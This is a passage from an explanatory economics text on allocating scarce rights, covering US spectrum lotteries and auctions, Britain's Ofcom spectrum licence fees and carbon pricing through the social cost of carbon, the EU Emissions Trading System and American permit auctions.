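Each person could enter the lottery once per market and had to show they could build and run a phone network. Consulting firms soon sold the required engineering plans and financial documents ready-made. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, reports that the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. One batch of 30 licences drew more than 5,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that applicants probably wasted between $500 million and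 $1 billion on the lotteries. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars on a single licence. Lotteries were faster than hearings but still took 412 days on average.

The lotteries also tested, on a large scale, the argument that resale makes the first allocation unimportant. Many winners did sell to phone companies, but assembling networks from these scattered licences was slow and expensive. Brokers alone earned an estimated $190 million from cellular licence deals in 1991. According to Hazlett, the FCC put brokers' total fees at over $1 billion in the first few years. National networks developed slowly in the United States, although customers wanted them and similarly wide networks were succeeding in Europe.

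*Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) identifies the holdout problem as one reason resale can take years. If a company has bought 19 of the 20 licences it needs for a regional network, the owner of the twentieth can demand far more than the licence is worth on its own, because without it the network has a gap in coverage. Every owner would like to be the last to sell, so all of them have a reason to wait.

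The FCC's map of 734 licence areas was also partly to blame, because buyers would have had to assemble networks under any method of allocation. Most other countries issued national licences. An auction at least lets buyers do much of this assembly before anyone else owns the licences.

### How the simultaneous multiple-round auction works

Congress authorised auctions in 1993 as part of a budget law. The FCC then had to design one for licences that were often worth more together than apart, because a phone company with neighbouring licences can spread its costs over more customers and avoid interference where the licence areas meet.

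Suppose the FCC is selling two licences, East and West. National wants to build one network across both areas, while two local companies want one area each. The table shows what the licences are worth to each company, in $ million.

| Bidder | East only | West only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Eastern | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Western | 0 | 45 | 45 |

National should get both licences, because they are worth 100 to it and a combined 85 to the two local companies. If the FCC sells East first, National has to pay more than 40 to win a licence that is worth only 30 to it without West, and it doesn't yet know what West will cost. If National avoids that risk and stops bidding at 30, Eastern wins East. West is then worth only 30 to National, so Western wins West.

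The simultaneous multiple-round auction, which Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee designed, sells both at once:

1. Each bidder pays a deposit that determines how many licences it can bid on. National pays for two and the others for one each.
2. In each round, bidders submit bids on any licences they want, up to that limit. The FCC then announces the highest bid on each.
3. In the next round, a new bid must beat the standing high bid by a minimum amount, here 1.
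4. The *activity rule* requires each bidder to keep using its limit, either by holding the high bid on a licence or by making a new bid. If National bids only on East in one round, it can pursue only one licence from then on.
5. Both licences stay open until a round passes with no new bid on either.

Eastern stops bidding at about 40 and Western at about 45, so National wins both licences for about 85. Throughout the auction, National can see roughly what the pair will cost. Without the activity rule, every bidder would prefer to wait and watch, and bidders would learn little from the early prices. The FCC's version requires less activity in the early rounds. Because bidding on both licences closes at the same time, a bidder who is outbid on one can also switch to the other.

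The design reduces National's risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose West is worth 75 to Western. National may already hold the high bid on East, at 40, when the price of West passes 60 and the pair costs more than the 100 it is worth to National. National will still bid up to 70 for West, because adding it to East would raise the value of its licences from 30 to 100. Western then outbids National, which has paid 40 for East, a licence worth only 30 to it alone.

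A *package bid*, which counts only if the bidder wins every licence in it, would solve this problem. But 99 licences can form more than 10²⁹ packages, and the FCC feared that such a complicated auction would break down.

### Bids as signals

Open bidding also helps bidders cooperate. If two companies each value East and West at 50, they can compete until both licences cost about 50 and neither company gains anything, or they can take one licence each at a low price. They are not allowed to discuss this, but in the early auctions they could put messages in their bids. A bid of $36,000,326 showed a special interest in licence number 326. Bidders also retaliated by raising the price of licences that a rival wanted, and raised bids by unusually large amounts to scare others away.

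The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a list of amounts, which ended the use of trailing digits. In 2008 it also began hiding who had made each bid. This makes retaliation harder, but enforcing it requires extensive rules on what companies may say to each other. Hazlett and colleagues accept the mainstream view that the problems were minor glitches in a successful programme.

### What the auctions achieved

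The first auction began on 25 July 1994 and sold ten paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds. The five largest licences, which were alike, sold for $80 million each. Between December 1994 and March 1995, the FCC sold 99 mobile phone licences for about $7 billion. In 42 of the 48 areas where it auctioned two equivalent licences, the final prices were no more than one minimum bid apart. A group made up of Sprint and three cable companies won 29 licences covering about 145 million people. Assembling that coverage through resale would have taken years.

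On average, an auctioned licence took 233 days from application to award. By the end of 2008, the FCC had held 73 auctions, sold 27,484 licences and raised $52.6 billion. The price of phone service fell from over 50 cents a minute before the 1995 sale to 6.4 cents in 2007. But the FCC was also ending a system with only two cellular companies in each area, so prices would probably have fallen substantially however it had allocated the new licences.

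Some people feared that companies would pass the cost of their bids on to customers. Kwerel and Strack argue that what a company has already paid for a licence doesn't change its most profitable price. They found that operators with free licences charged no less than those that had bought theirs. GAO, Congress's audit office, also found that auctions seemed to raise customers' prices little, if at all.

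The government's earnings seem to have depended heavily on competition. In the 1995 sale, bidders paid deposits for only 1.9 times as many licences as were available, measured by population. The FCC had largely kept existing cellular companies from bidding where they already operated, and it had let likely rivals join forces. Licences sold for an average of 51 cents per person per megahertz (a unit of bandwidth). In a sale that ended in January 1997, this ratio was 1.7 and the average price was 33 cents. In a sale between those two, the ratio was 6.7 and the average price was $1.35, though competition was not the only cause of that price.

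### The winner's curse and the C block

Suppose a licence will earn any owner $100 million, but nobody knows this yet. Five companies estimate its value at $70 million, $85 million, $100 million, $115 million and $130 million. Their average is right, but if each is willing to bid up to its own estimate, the most optimistic company wins for about $115 million and loses $15 million. This is the *winner's curse*. When bidders are unsure what something is worth, the winner tends to be the one that overestimated it most. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding below their estimates. Seeing others drop out also helps, because it suggests that their estimates were lower.

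In 1996 the FCC gave bidders less reason to be cautious. Congress had told it to make sure that small businesses won some licences, so it reserved 493 for them, called the C block. Almost all the bidders received a 25% discount. Winners had to pay only 10% of the price by the time they received their licences, then only interest for six years, and the rest over the next four. The interest rate was about 6.5% to 7%, while Hazlett and colleagues estimate that these firms would have paid around 14% to borrow elsewhere.

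These terms let bidders gamble with the government's money. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $50 million. A bidder paying cash should offer no more than $100 million. A bidder that pays 10% down and can walk away from the rest can offer about $136 million and break even on average, if we ignore interest. It gains about $14 million if the licence is worth $150 million, and otherwise defaults and loses its deposit of about $14 million.

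After 184 rounds, bids in the C block totalled over $10 billion. Bazelon and colleagues attribute between one-third and two-thirds of the price increase over the 1995 sale to the loan terms, and the rest to stronger competition and a more optimistic market. Two winners defaulted immediately, including one that had bid $874 million for 17 licences. The FCC quickly resold those licences for about the same amount, but later defaults were much harder to resolve.

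The largest winner, NextWave, had bid $4.8 billion. In 1997 the FCC saw the danger of bankruptcies and asked Congress to declare that bankruptcy courts could not tie up licences. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and the FCC cancelled its licences and included them in a 2001 auction that raised almost $17 billion. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law did not allow the FCC to cancel licences just because NextWave hadn't paid for them. NextWave returned some of its licences in a 2004 settlement and ended up paying $1.6 billion in cash. Another winner, GWI, had bid about $1.1 billion and paid $200 million.

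Operators had to wait until 2004 or 2005 for most of the C block and a smaller block sold on similar terms. Hazlett and colleagues put the cost of this delay at $65 billion or more, which is more than the FCC's auctions had raised in total by 2008. Their estimate depends on how much the extra spectrum would have lowered phone prices, but even a fraction of that amount would exceed any extra revenue from the generous terms. Bazelon and colleagues blamed the financing rather than the auction. The FCC suspended instalment payments in 1997 and began requiring winners to pay in full after the bidding.

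### Discounts and the firms that claim them

The FCC kept *bidder credits*, which are discounts for small firms. With a 25% credit, a small firm that values a licence at $80 million can bid almost $107 million, because it will pay only three-quarters of its bid. If a rival values the licence at $120 million, the rival still wins but pays about $107 million instead of $80 million. If the rival values it at only $100 million, the small firm wins, even though the licence is worth more to the rival. A credit can therefore raise revenue or give a licence to a firm that values it less, and the FCC can't tell which in advance without knowing the bidders' valuations.

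Credits also encourage large companies to bid through small ones. Under the C-block rules, outside investors could own up to 85% of a "small" business if the qualifying owners kept voting control. NextWave's backers included Qualcomm and Sony, and its rivals complained that winners like NextWave were fronts for larger companies. But phone networks are expensive to build, and a truly small firm could hardly have built one without such investors.

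The same problem arose on a larger scale in an auction that ended in 2015. Two small firms, Northstar and SNR, claimed $3.3 billion in credits although the satellite television company Dish owned 85% of each. The FCC decided that Dish effectively controlled them and refused the credits. The two firms paid full price for some of their licences and defaulted on the others.

Congress let the FCC's auction authority lapse in March 2023 and restored it in July 2025, to run until 2034. The FCC scheduled its next auction for June 2026. Most of the licences on offer were ones Northstar and SNR had given up more than ten years earlier.

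## Britain's annual fees for mobile spectrum

Britain also gave away its first mobile phone frequencies, but it later charged annual fees for them instead of auctioning them. Vodafone and the company now called Virgin Media O2 received the 900 MHz band in 1985. The government licensed the 1800 MHz band in 1991, and EE and Three now hold most of it. The Court of Appeal's *EE Ltd v Office of Communications & Ors* (2017), a ruling on a later dispute over the fees, describes the allocation as essentially first come, first served.

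A 1998 law allowed licence fees to exceed the cost of running the licensing system. In 1999 the government introduced *administered incentive pricing*, an annual fee that reflects what the spectrum would be worth to someone else. Ofcom, the communications regulator, took over the fees in 2004.

### A fee equal to the next user's value

The fee should equal the spectrum's *opportunity cost*, its value in the best alternative use. The best alternative user of these bands is probably another mobile operator, according to Ofcom's *Review of Annual Licence Fees* (2024).

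Suppose 1 MHz is worth £1.5 million a year to the operator that holds it and £1.1 million to the rival that values it most. The right fee is £1.1 million. The holder pays it and keeps the spectrum, much as the winner of a uniform-price auction pays the highest losing bid. If the spectrum is later worth only £0.8 million to the holder, the holder saves money by giving it back, and the rival can have it. The fee also affects how operators build their networks. They can carry more traffic by using more spectrum or by building more masts, and if spectrum is free they will keep too much of it.

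But a holder that can sell its licence already has a reason to give up spectrum that a rival values more, even without a fee. The operator Three made this objection, noting that these licences had been tradable since 2011. Ofcom's *Annual Licence Fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz frequency bands* (2018) replies that many resale markets work too poorly to be relied on, and that a manager under pressure to cut spending may notice a bill more than a missed chance to sell.

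### Estimating opportunity cost

One way to estimate opportunity cost is to find the *least-cost alternative*, the cheapest way for an operator to provide the same service without the spectrum. Suppose another 10 MHz would spare an operator from building 500 masts that cost £20,000 a year each, saving it £10 million a year, or £1 million per MHz. If newer equipment could do the same job for £6 million a year, the operator would buy that instead of building the masts, and the estimate would fall to £0.6 million per MHz.

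This method needs no auction, but the regulator has to know what networks cost and how much traffic they will carry. It can also miss part of the value, because extra spectrum may let an operator earn more by offering a better service, as well as saving it money.

The early fees were well below the estimates. A report commissioned in 1996 recommended raising fees tenfold to reflect opportunity cost. The government set them at half the recommended amount and phased in the increase over three years. The rates it set in 2002 were still in force in 2015.

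In 2009 Ofcom planned to set new fees using economic models, the costs of alternatives and auction results. It warned that auction prices might not reflect the long-run opportunity cost, and said they would be only one input. In 2010 the government directed Ofcom to make the fees reflect "full market value", with particular regard to the bids in an upcoming auction of two other bands, 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz. Vodafone and EE later asked Ofcom to give more weight to network costs. EE took this complaint to the High Court and lost.

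### From an auction price to an annual fee

Ofcom held that auction in 2013, but nobody had ever auctioned the 900 MHz band in Britain. Ofcom's *Annual licence fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz spectrum* (2015) therefore worked out the fee for 900 MHz from the price of its neighbour:

1. From the bids for the 800 MHz band, Ofcom estimated a market value of £30 million per MHz. Bidders had expected to pay for preventing interference with television, so Ofcom added £3 million to find what the spectrum would be worth without that cost.
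2. It compared the prices of the two bands in European countries that had auctioned both, giving most weight to Austria, Germany and Ireland. It judged that 900 MHz was worth about 55% as much as 800 MHz, or £18 million per MHz.
3. It spread this lump sum over 20 years. Without interest, that would be £0.9 million a year. With a discount rate of 1.8% above inflation, it is about £1.06 million.
4. Annual fees get better tax treatment than a lump sum, so Ofcom added 6.4%. This brought the fee to £1.128 million per MHz, which would then rise with consumer prices.

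The last two calculations amount to multiplying the lump sum by 6.27%, which Ofcom calls the annualisation rate. Vodafone held 34.8 MHz in the band, so its fee was about £39 million a year.

For 1800 MHz, Ofcom used what it calls the distance method. From prices abroad, it estimated that the band's value lay 27% of the way from the value of 2.6 GHz (£5.5 million) to that of 800 MHz (£33 million). That gives about £13 million.

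The results were sensitive to individual auctions. TelecomTV's *Ofcom sets new annual licence fees for mobile spectrum* (2015) reports that the final 900 MHz fee was 24% lower than Ofcom had proposed seven months earlier. Most of the drop was due to an auction in Germany that June, and the rest to a change in the discount rate. The operators' total fees for the two bands were still set to rise from about £64 million to about £200 million a year.

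### The court case and the 2018 reset

EE challenged the new fees, and in November 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed them because Ofcom had refused to consider how they would affect competition, investment and consumers. Ofcom had thought the government's direction left it no choice. The court ruled that a minister could direct how Ofcom carried out its work but could not release it from its legal duties. It did not find that Ofcom had misjudged the market value.

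The old fees came back into force, and the operators sued to recover what they had overpaid. Blackstone Chambers, a group of barristers, reports that the courts awarded them more than £218 million plus interest.

In 2018 Ofcom estimated the market value again, and then considered whether its duties called for a different fee. BT, which by then owned EE, wanted Ofcom to examine a full range of fees, including zero. Ofcom decided that any fee below market value would be arbitrary and would subsidise some operators at the expense of others. Its new fees were almost the same as the ones the court had quashed.

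### The 2025 revaluation

The 2018 fees rose with inflation each year. In March 2024 BT asked for a review, arguing that the fees no longer matched the market. Ofcom proposed new fees that December and settled on lower ones in July 2025 (Ofcom, 2025). The table shows how the fee for 1 MHz in the 900 MHz band changed. The first two money columns use the prices in each decision, and the last adjusts for inflation.

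| Decision | Lump sum | Annualisation rate | Annual fee | Annual fee in 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £18m | 6.27% | £1.128m | £1.54m |
| 2018 | £19m | 5.75% | £1.093m | £1.39m |
| 2024 proposal | £17.2m | 6.38% | £1.097m | £1.10m |
| 2025 | £16.3m | 6.33% | £1.032m | £1.03m |

After inflation, the lump sum hardly changed between 2015 and 2018, and the fee fell because borrowing had become cheaper. Between 2018 and 2025 the lump sum fell by a third. Higher borrowing costs offset some of this, so the fee fell by 26%, as did the fee for 1800 MHz. The operators' total bill, which by now included a third band at 2100 MHz, fell from about £325 million to about £265 million a year.

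Most of the fall came from Ofcom's choice of a different auction as its starting point. The 800 MHz band had sold for £45.1 million per MHz in 2013, in 2024 prices, when it was the only low-frequency band that could carry the new 4G services. The similar 700 MHz band sold for only £17.2 million per MHz in 2021. By then, operators could use all the low bands in much the same way, so Ofcom gave 900 MHz the same price as 700 MHz. A 2023 auction in Croatia supported this, because 800 MHz sold there for only 3% more than 900 MHz. But applying the same Croatian result to the 2013 British price would have put 900 MHz at £43.9 million per MHz.

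The evidence for 1800 MHz varied even more. Older auctions implied average values of £8.1 million per MHz using Italian prices and £40.2 million using Danish ones. Ofcom gave these little weight and proposed £12.7 million, based mainly on recent auctions in Belgium and Hungary. Prices differed even between British auctions. Spectrum at 3.4 GHz sold for £9.6 million per MHz in 2018, and spectrum at 3.6 GHz, which has the same uses, sold for £5.2 million three years later. Ofcom acknowledged that there is no single right way to make these estimates.

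Operators also objected to the inflation adjustment, which had raised the 2021 price of 700 MHz from £14 million to £17.2 million. Vodafone said spectrum could not have gained so much value while the industry's revenue stood still. Virgin Media O2 complained in its *Ofcom Review of Annual Licence Fees Consultation* (2025) that market values had fallen since the last review while fees had risen. Ofcom replied that operators' profits were a better guide than revenue, and that their combined profits before interest, tax and depreciation were 8% higher in 2023 than in 2018, after inflation. Those profits were, however, 15% below their 2020 peak. Ofcom kept the adjustment, but ISPreview's *Ofcom Cuts UK Mobile Licence Fees for 900MHz and 1800MHz by GBP60m* (2025) reports that Ofcom's final decision cut the lump sums by 5%, partly in case values had fallen since the last auctions.

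### Whether anyone gave spectrum back

The fees were supposed to move spectrum to whoever valued it most, but there is little sign that they did. Each operator held the same amount of the 900 and 1800 MHz bands in 2024 as in 2018. The operators that valued the spectrum most may already have held it. BT argued that they did, because operators design their networks around the frequencies they have, which makes those frequencies worth more to them than to anyone else. If so, the fees raised money for the Treasury but did not improve the allocation.

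Operators have traded other spectrum. BT cited sales in the 1.4 GHz and 28 GHz bands, and Three acquired some at 3.4 GHz by buying another company. These deals show that resale is possible, but not that fees caused it. An Ofcom rule may have discouraged trading by requiring an operator to pay all the instalments of its annual fee before it could sell. Ofcom's *Decision to amend the Mobile Trading Regulations* (2025) removed that requirement.

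Three operators held about 20 MHz of spectrum near 2100 MHz after an auction in 2000. They paid no annual fee for it and never used it for high-powered mobile services. In 2023 Ofcom decided to take it back with five years' notice, and to charge no annual fee in the meantime. A fee might have led the operators to return the spectrum sooner, unless the spectrum was worth so little to others that the right fee was close to zero.

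Ofcom's point about managers and budgets should apply especially to public bodies, which may not get to keep the money from a sale. The clearest example of a public body giving up spectrum is the Ministry of Defence, which released the 190 MHz that Ofcom auctioned in 2018. But it did so under a government programme to free up public spectrum, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of fees.

### Are the fees too high?

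Vodafone argued that setting the fee too high, which can leave spectrum idle, does much more damage than setting it too low. Ofcom agreed and said it had chosen cautious estimates for this reason.

Ofcom set the 900 MHz fee cautiously, but by 2024 inflation had raised it to about 35% more than the figure Ofcom chose a year later. Neither holder gave any of the band back, so the spectrum was apparently still worth more to them than the fee. The excess seems to have cost the operators money without leaving any of this spectrum idle.

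Operators say they would otherwise invest this money in their networks. Three wants the fees abolished, and TelcoTitans' *Ofcom yields, slashes UK spectrum fees* reports that operators are lobbying the Treasury to spend the proceeds on rural 5G. Ofcom replies that companies pay market prices for their other inputs, and that cheap spectrum would distort their choice between spectrum and equipment. An operator that keeps its spectrum owes the same fee whether or not it builds a new mast, so the fee doesn't make the mast less profitable. The fee could still delay construction if the operator has trouble borrowing. The 2018 fees were about £190 million a year, roughly 4% of the operators' 2017 profits of £5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation.

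### A price copied from auctions

The set price came to depend on auctions for its accuracy. By 2025 the 900 MHz fee was essentially the price from one British auction, adjusted for inflation, cut by 5% and divided into annual payments. Ofcom concluded in a January 2024 review that the system works only if there are enough comparable prices to set fees from. A regulator pricing something that nobody has auctioned would have to rely on cost models, which Ofcom had in practice largely abandoned for these bands.

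Auction prices also reflect only what spectrum is worth to operators. A report for the government's culture department, DCMS (2015), distinguishes a service's value to its users from its value to other people, and the fee leaves out the value to other people. In 2014, for example, each operator promised to provide voice coverage across 90% of the country. Ofcom decided that this should not change the fees, because operators had to keep the promise whether or not they acquired more spectrum, so it did not affect what they would pay for another megahertz.

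The fees don't measure harm either. Ofcom cut the fees for 900 and 1800 MHz in 2025 because it thought the spectrum had become less valuable to phone companies. Its calculation did not include the transmitters' effect on bystanders.

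## Carbon emissions under taxes, free allowances and auctions

Britain based its spectrum fees on what operators would pay, but for carbon dioxide governments have tried to estimate the harm itself, as Pigou recommended. This estimate is called the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will do over the following centuries.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates it in four steps, which EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) sets out:

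1. Project population, income and emissions up to the year 2300.
2. Use a climate model to turn those emissions into temperatures and sea levels.
3. Estimate the damage in money, including deaths from heat, lost crops, energy bills and flooded coasts.
4. Discount future damage to a single present value.

EPA then repeats the calculation with a small extra amount of carbon dioxide emitted in one year. The social cost is the increase in damage divided by the number of extra tonnes.

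Discounting matters so much because a tonne emitted today keeps doing damage for a very long time. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as about $1.

Economists often calculate the discount rate as r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is how much less people value wellbeing because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, set ρ at 0.2% and η at 1.24. With growth of 1.5% a year, the rate is about 2.1%. With no growth it is 0.2%, so future damage counts for far more if people don't get richer.

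### How the official US figure moved

The United States has never had a federal carbon tax, but its agencies used the social cost of carbon to judge whether regulations were worth their cost. They began doing so regularly after 2008, when an appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the government had put no value on the emissions the rule would prevent. The court accepted that estimates varied, but said the value was "certainly not zero".

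| Period | Cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, final estimates | $50 | Damage worldwide, 3% discount rate |
| First Trump administration | $7 | Damage in the US only, 3% |
| Biden, from 2021 | $51 | Obama's estimates, adjusted for inflation |
| EPA under Biden, from 2023 | $190 | Damage worldwide, new models, 2% |
| Second Trump administration | No official figure | Agencies told not to value the damage |

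The first two figures, from GAO, are in 2018 dollars and the next two are in 2020 dollars.

The first Trump administration kept the climate models and changed only whose damage it counted and how it discounted future damage. Agencies also had to report a figure using a 7% discount rate, which, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, lowered the cost to as little as $1. The argument for counting only domestic damage is that Americans pay for American regulations. But if every country did this, each would ignore most of the harm it causes, which is the problem a carbon price is supposed to solve.

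The rise to $190 had several causes. Rennert and colleagues, whose damage estimates are one of the three sets that EPA averaged, broke down a similar increase, from $44 in an older model to $185 in their own. New projections and a new climate model added $15, and newer research on damage added $21. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% added the other $105, or 74% of the increase.

That share depends partly on the order of the steps, because a lower discount rate multiplies whatever damage is already in the model. If the rate cut had come first and had the same proportional effect, it would have added about $58, a 41% share, and would still have been the largest single cause. Rennert and colleagues justify the lower rate by noting that inflation-adjusted interest rates had fallen for decades. In EPA's results, a rate of 2.5% gives $120 and a rate of 1.5% gives $340.

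The damage estimates are also uncertain. Temperature-related deaths account for $90 of the $185 and agriculture for $84, but the plausible range for agriculture runs from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263. The EPA thought its total was probably too low because it left out most damage from extreme weather and any sudden collapse of natural systems.

Other researchers get very different answers. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* describes a recent version of the older model, which gives $66 if current policies continue. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, get more than $1,200. They compare economic output with the temperature of the whole planet, which tracks extreme weather more closely than a single country's temperature does. But other events that affected the world economy in a hot year can distort this comparison, so Kopits, Kraynak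 and colleagues (2025) leave such studies out of their synthesis, *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*.

### No official figure since 2025

In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained the official figure for the social cost of carbon. That May, Clark (2025), the White House official in charge of regulatory review, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would rarely if ever need to put a money value on emissions. He argued that the uncertainties are too great and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. EPA followed this approach a month later, when it proposed repealing limits on power plant emissions without putting a dollar value on the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

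The administration has also started repealing the regulations themselves. In February 2026 it repealed the climate standards for vehicles and the scientific finding behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026). National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026) reports that in September the administration repealed part of the power plant rules and proposed repealing the rest.

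Clark is right about the uncertainty, but leaving damage out of a cost-benefit comparison has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Zero is outside the range of the main estimates, even for damage to the United States alone. In a revision dated October 2026, Kopits and colleagues, most of whom work at EPA but write in their own names, put that damage at $46 to $99 for a tonne emitted in 2030. The first Trump administration put it at $8, partly because it used a discount rate of 3% instead of 2%.

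A tax that followed the official figure would have gone from $50 to $7, back to $51, up to $190 and then to nothing within about nine years. Power stations last for decades, so their builders would have had little idea what tax rate to plan for.

### Europe gives permits away

The European Union chose a cap, and its Emissions Trading System opened in 2005, covering power stations and heavy industry. National governments had to give away at least 95% of the permits in the first three years. They lacked reliable emissions records for many plants, so they depended heavily on companies' own estimates of what they would need.

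The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that 2005 emissions were about 4% below the number of permits. The permit price, which had reached about €30, roughly halved within weeks. Companies could not save these permits for the next period, which began in 2008, so by late 2007 a permit was worth almost nothing. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, caution that some of the surplus may have come from companies cutting emissions because permits had a price. But the cap was clearly too loose to create much scarcity.

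While permits were still valuable, power companies made large profits from getting them free. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a permit sells for €20. Each megawatt-hour uses €18 of permits that the company could have sold, so it won't generate unless the electricity price covers that €18. If coal plants set the market price, the price rises by €18. A company that received 95% of its permits free spends only €0.90 of that on permits and keeps the other €17.10.

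*CO2 Cost Pass-through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the value of their permits. *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (Fabra and Reguant, 2014) found that power companies in Spain passed on almost all of their emissions costs.

This is compatible with the evidence from phone companies, which charged customers about the same whether they had bought their licences or received them free. The two cases differ because a power station uses up permits with every megawatt-hour, however it got them, while a phone company can carry another call without using up its licence.

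Auctioning the permits would therefore leave the electricity price about the same and move the €17.10 to the government. A nuclear plant would receive a windfall of €18 per megawatt-hour under either method, because it needs no permits but sells electricity at the same higher price.

### The move to auctions and the surplus

Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits in sealed-bid, uniform-price auctions, with exceptions for some poorer member states. Factories still receive many permits free. Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel* (2026) reports that governments auction up to 57% of permits between 2021 and 2030 and give most of the rest to companies that might otherwise move production abroad. A factory's share depends on a benchmark, the average emissions of the cleanest 10% of plants making the same product.

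The auctions could not correct a cap that turned out to be too high. The recession after 2008 reduced emissions, so unused permits piled up, and the price fell below €5 in 2013. Governments still found buyers for the permits they offered, but at a price far below most estimates of the damage each tonne of emissions causes. The EU had set no fixed reserve price, which would have kept some permits off the market.

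The EU responded with a rule about quantities instead. The *market stability reserve*, which began operating in 2019, withholds permits from auctions when companies hold too many and releases them when companies hold too few. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026) reports that the surplus in 2025 was about 1,023 million permits. When the surplus is this size, the reserve takes everything above 833 million, so it will withhold 190 million permits.

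The reserve reacts slowly because the EU first has to count the previous year's surplus. It will withhold those permits from auctions between September 2026 and August 2027, whereas a reserve price would act on the day of the auction. But since 2023 the EU has permanently cancelled any permits the reserve holds above a limit of 400 million. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026).

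Officials now worry about shortages in the 2030s. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed stopping the cancellations. Member states wanted to suspend them until the end of 2030 and then double the limit to 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). On 20 October, member states and the European Parliament agreed to keep the cancellations but raise the limit to 700 million, Kefeli (2026) reports in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*. Both sides must still formally adopt the deal.

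The EU permit price has been much higher in recent years, mostly between $70 and $90 a tonne, according to Heatmap. The EU's border levy on imports, which follows the price in the permit auctions, was €82.32 a tonne for the third quarter of 2026, according to a headline on Kefeli's news site. That is still well below the EPA's $190 estimate of the harm from a tonne of emissions. The EU sets its cap to meet emissions targets, such as a 90% cut from 1990 levels by 2040, so nothing in the system makes the auction price equal the harm.

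Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which argues for a similar market for compute, reports that emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47% since 2005. Subsidies for wind and solar power and the recession caused part of that fall, so the 47% figure overstates the effect of the permits.

### Floors and ceilings in American auctions

American states set price limits in their carbon auctions early on. In 2008 a group of northeastern states began selling permits to power stations through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). The states sell about 90% of the permits in quarterly sealed-bid, uniform-price auctions. The first reserve price, the minimum at which permits could be sold, was $1.86 a ton.

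Cheap natural gas soon replaced much of the region's coal and oil, so power stations needed fewer permits than the states had expected. Ten auctions in a row, from September 2010 to December 2012, cleared at the reserve price. In September 2011 buyers took less than a fifth of the permits on offer. The reserve price kept some revenue coming in and held back permits that would otherwise have added to the surplus. It also made it obvious that the cap was loose, and the states cut the cap by 45% for 2014.

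RGGI added a limited price ceiling the same year. If the price reaches a trigger, which was $4 in 2014, the states sell extra permits from a reserve of fixed size. These sales slow a price rise but can't stop it after the reserve runs out. Power stations bought the whole reserve in March 2014 and again in September 2015, when the price ended two cents above that year's $6 trigger. They bought part of it in December 2021 and bought from it again in 2023 and 2024.

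California has held quarterly auctions of the same kind since 2012. Its reserve price started at $10 and rises each year by 5% plus inflation. Investor-owned electric utilities receive free permits, but they have to sell them at the auction and spend the money on their customers, so they can't keep a windfall as European power companies did.

The price floor has mattered in California too, where five auctions in a row cleared at the floor from February 2016 to February 2017, followed by two in 2020 and one in May 2025. In May 2016, buyers took only about 11% of the permits on offer for immediate use. They already had enough, and they did not know whether the programme would survive a lawsuit or continue after 2020. Demand recovered in 2017, when the state won in an appeals court and the legislature extended the programme to 2030.

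Since 2021 California has also had a firm price ceiling, which started at $65. At the ceiling price, the state must sell companies as many extra permits as they need to comply. By the end of 2025 the auction price had never come close to the ceiling.

Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, offered an explanation for why the price floor and ceiling matter so often. Using information available before the California market opened, they found that the economy and other climate policies could change emissions by far more than any politically acceptable permit price could. Demand for permits therefore responds little to price, so small errors in the cap produce large price changes, and the clearing price is likely to end up at the floor or the ceiling. If they are right, officials determine much of the price when they set a carbon auction's floor and ceiling.

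The EU will try a soft ceiling in its second carbon market, which will cover fuel for road transport and heating from 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* reports that the EU will release 40 million extra permits, twice as many as it first planned, if the price exceeds €45 (in 2020 prices). The price can still rise above that level, as in RGGI.

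### Whether the first allocation matters

Coase's argument implies that a plant should emit the same amount whether it gets its permits free or has to buy them. Comparing plants that received many free permits with plants that received few would not test this, because governments gave the most permits to the plants that emitted the most.

RECLAIM, a programme in southern California, provided a better test. It has capped emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, since 1994. The regulator randomly assigned each facility to one of two staggered annual cycles, so similar facilities had different schedules of free permits. In *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, Fowlie and Perloff (2013) used this random difference to test whether facilities with more free permits emitted more. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of free permits made no difference.

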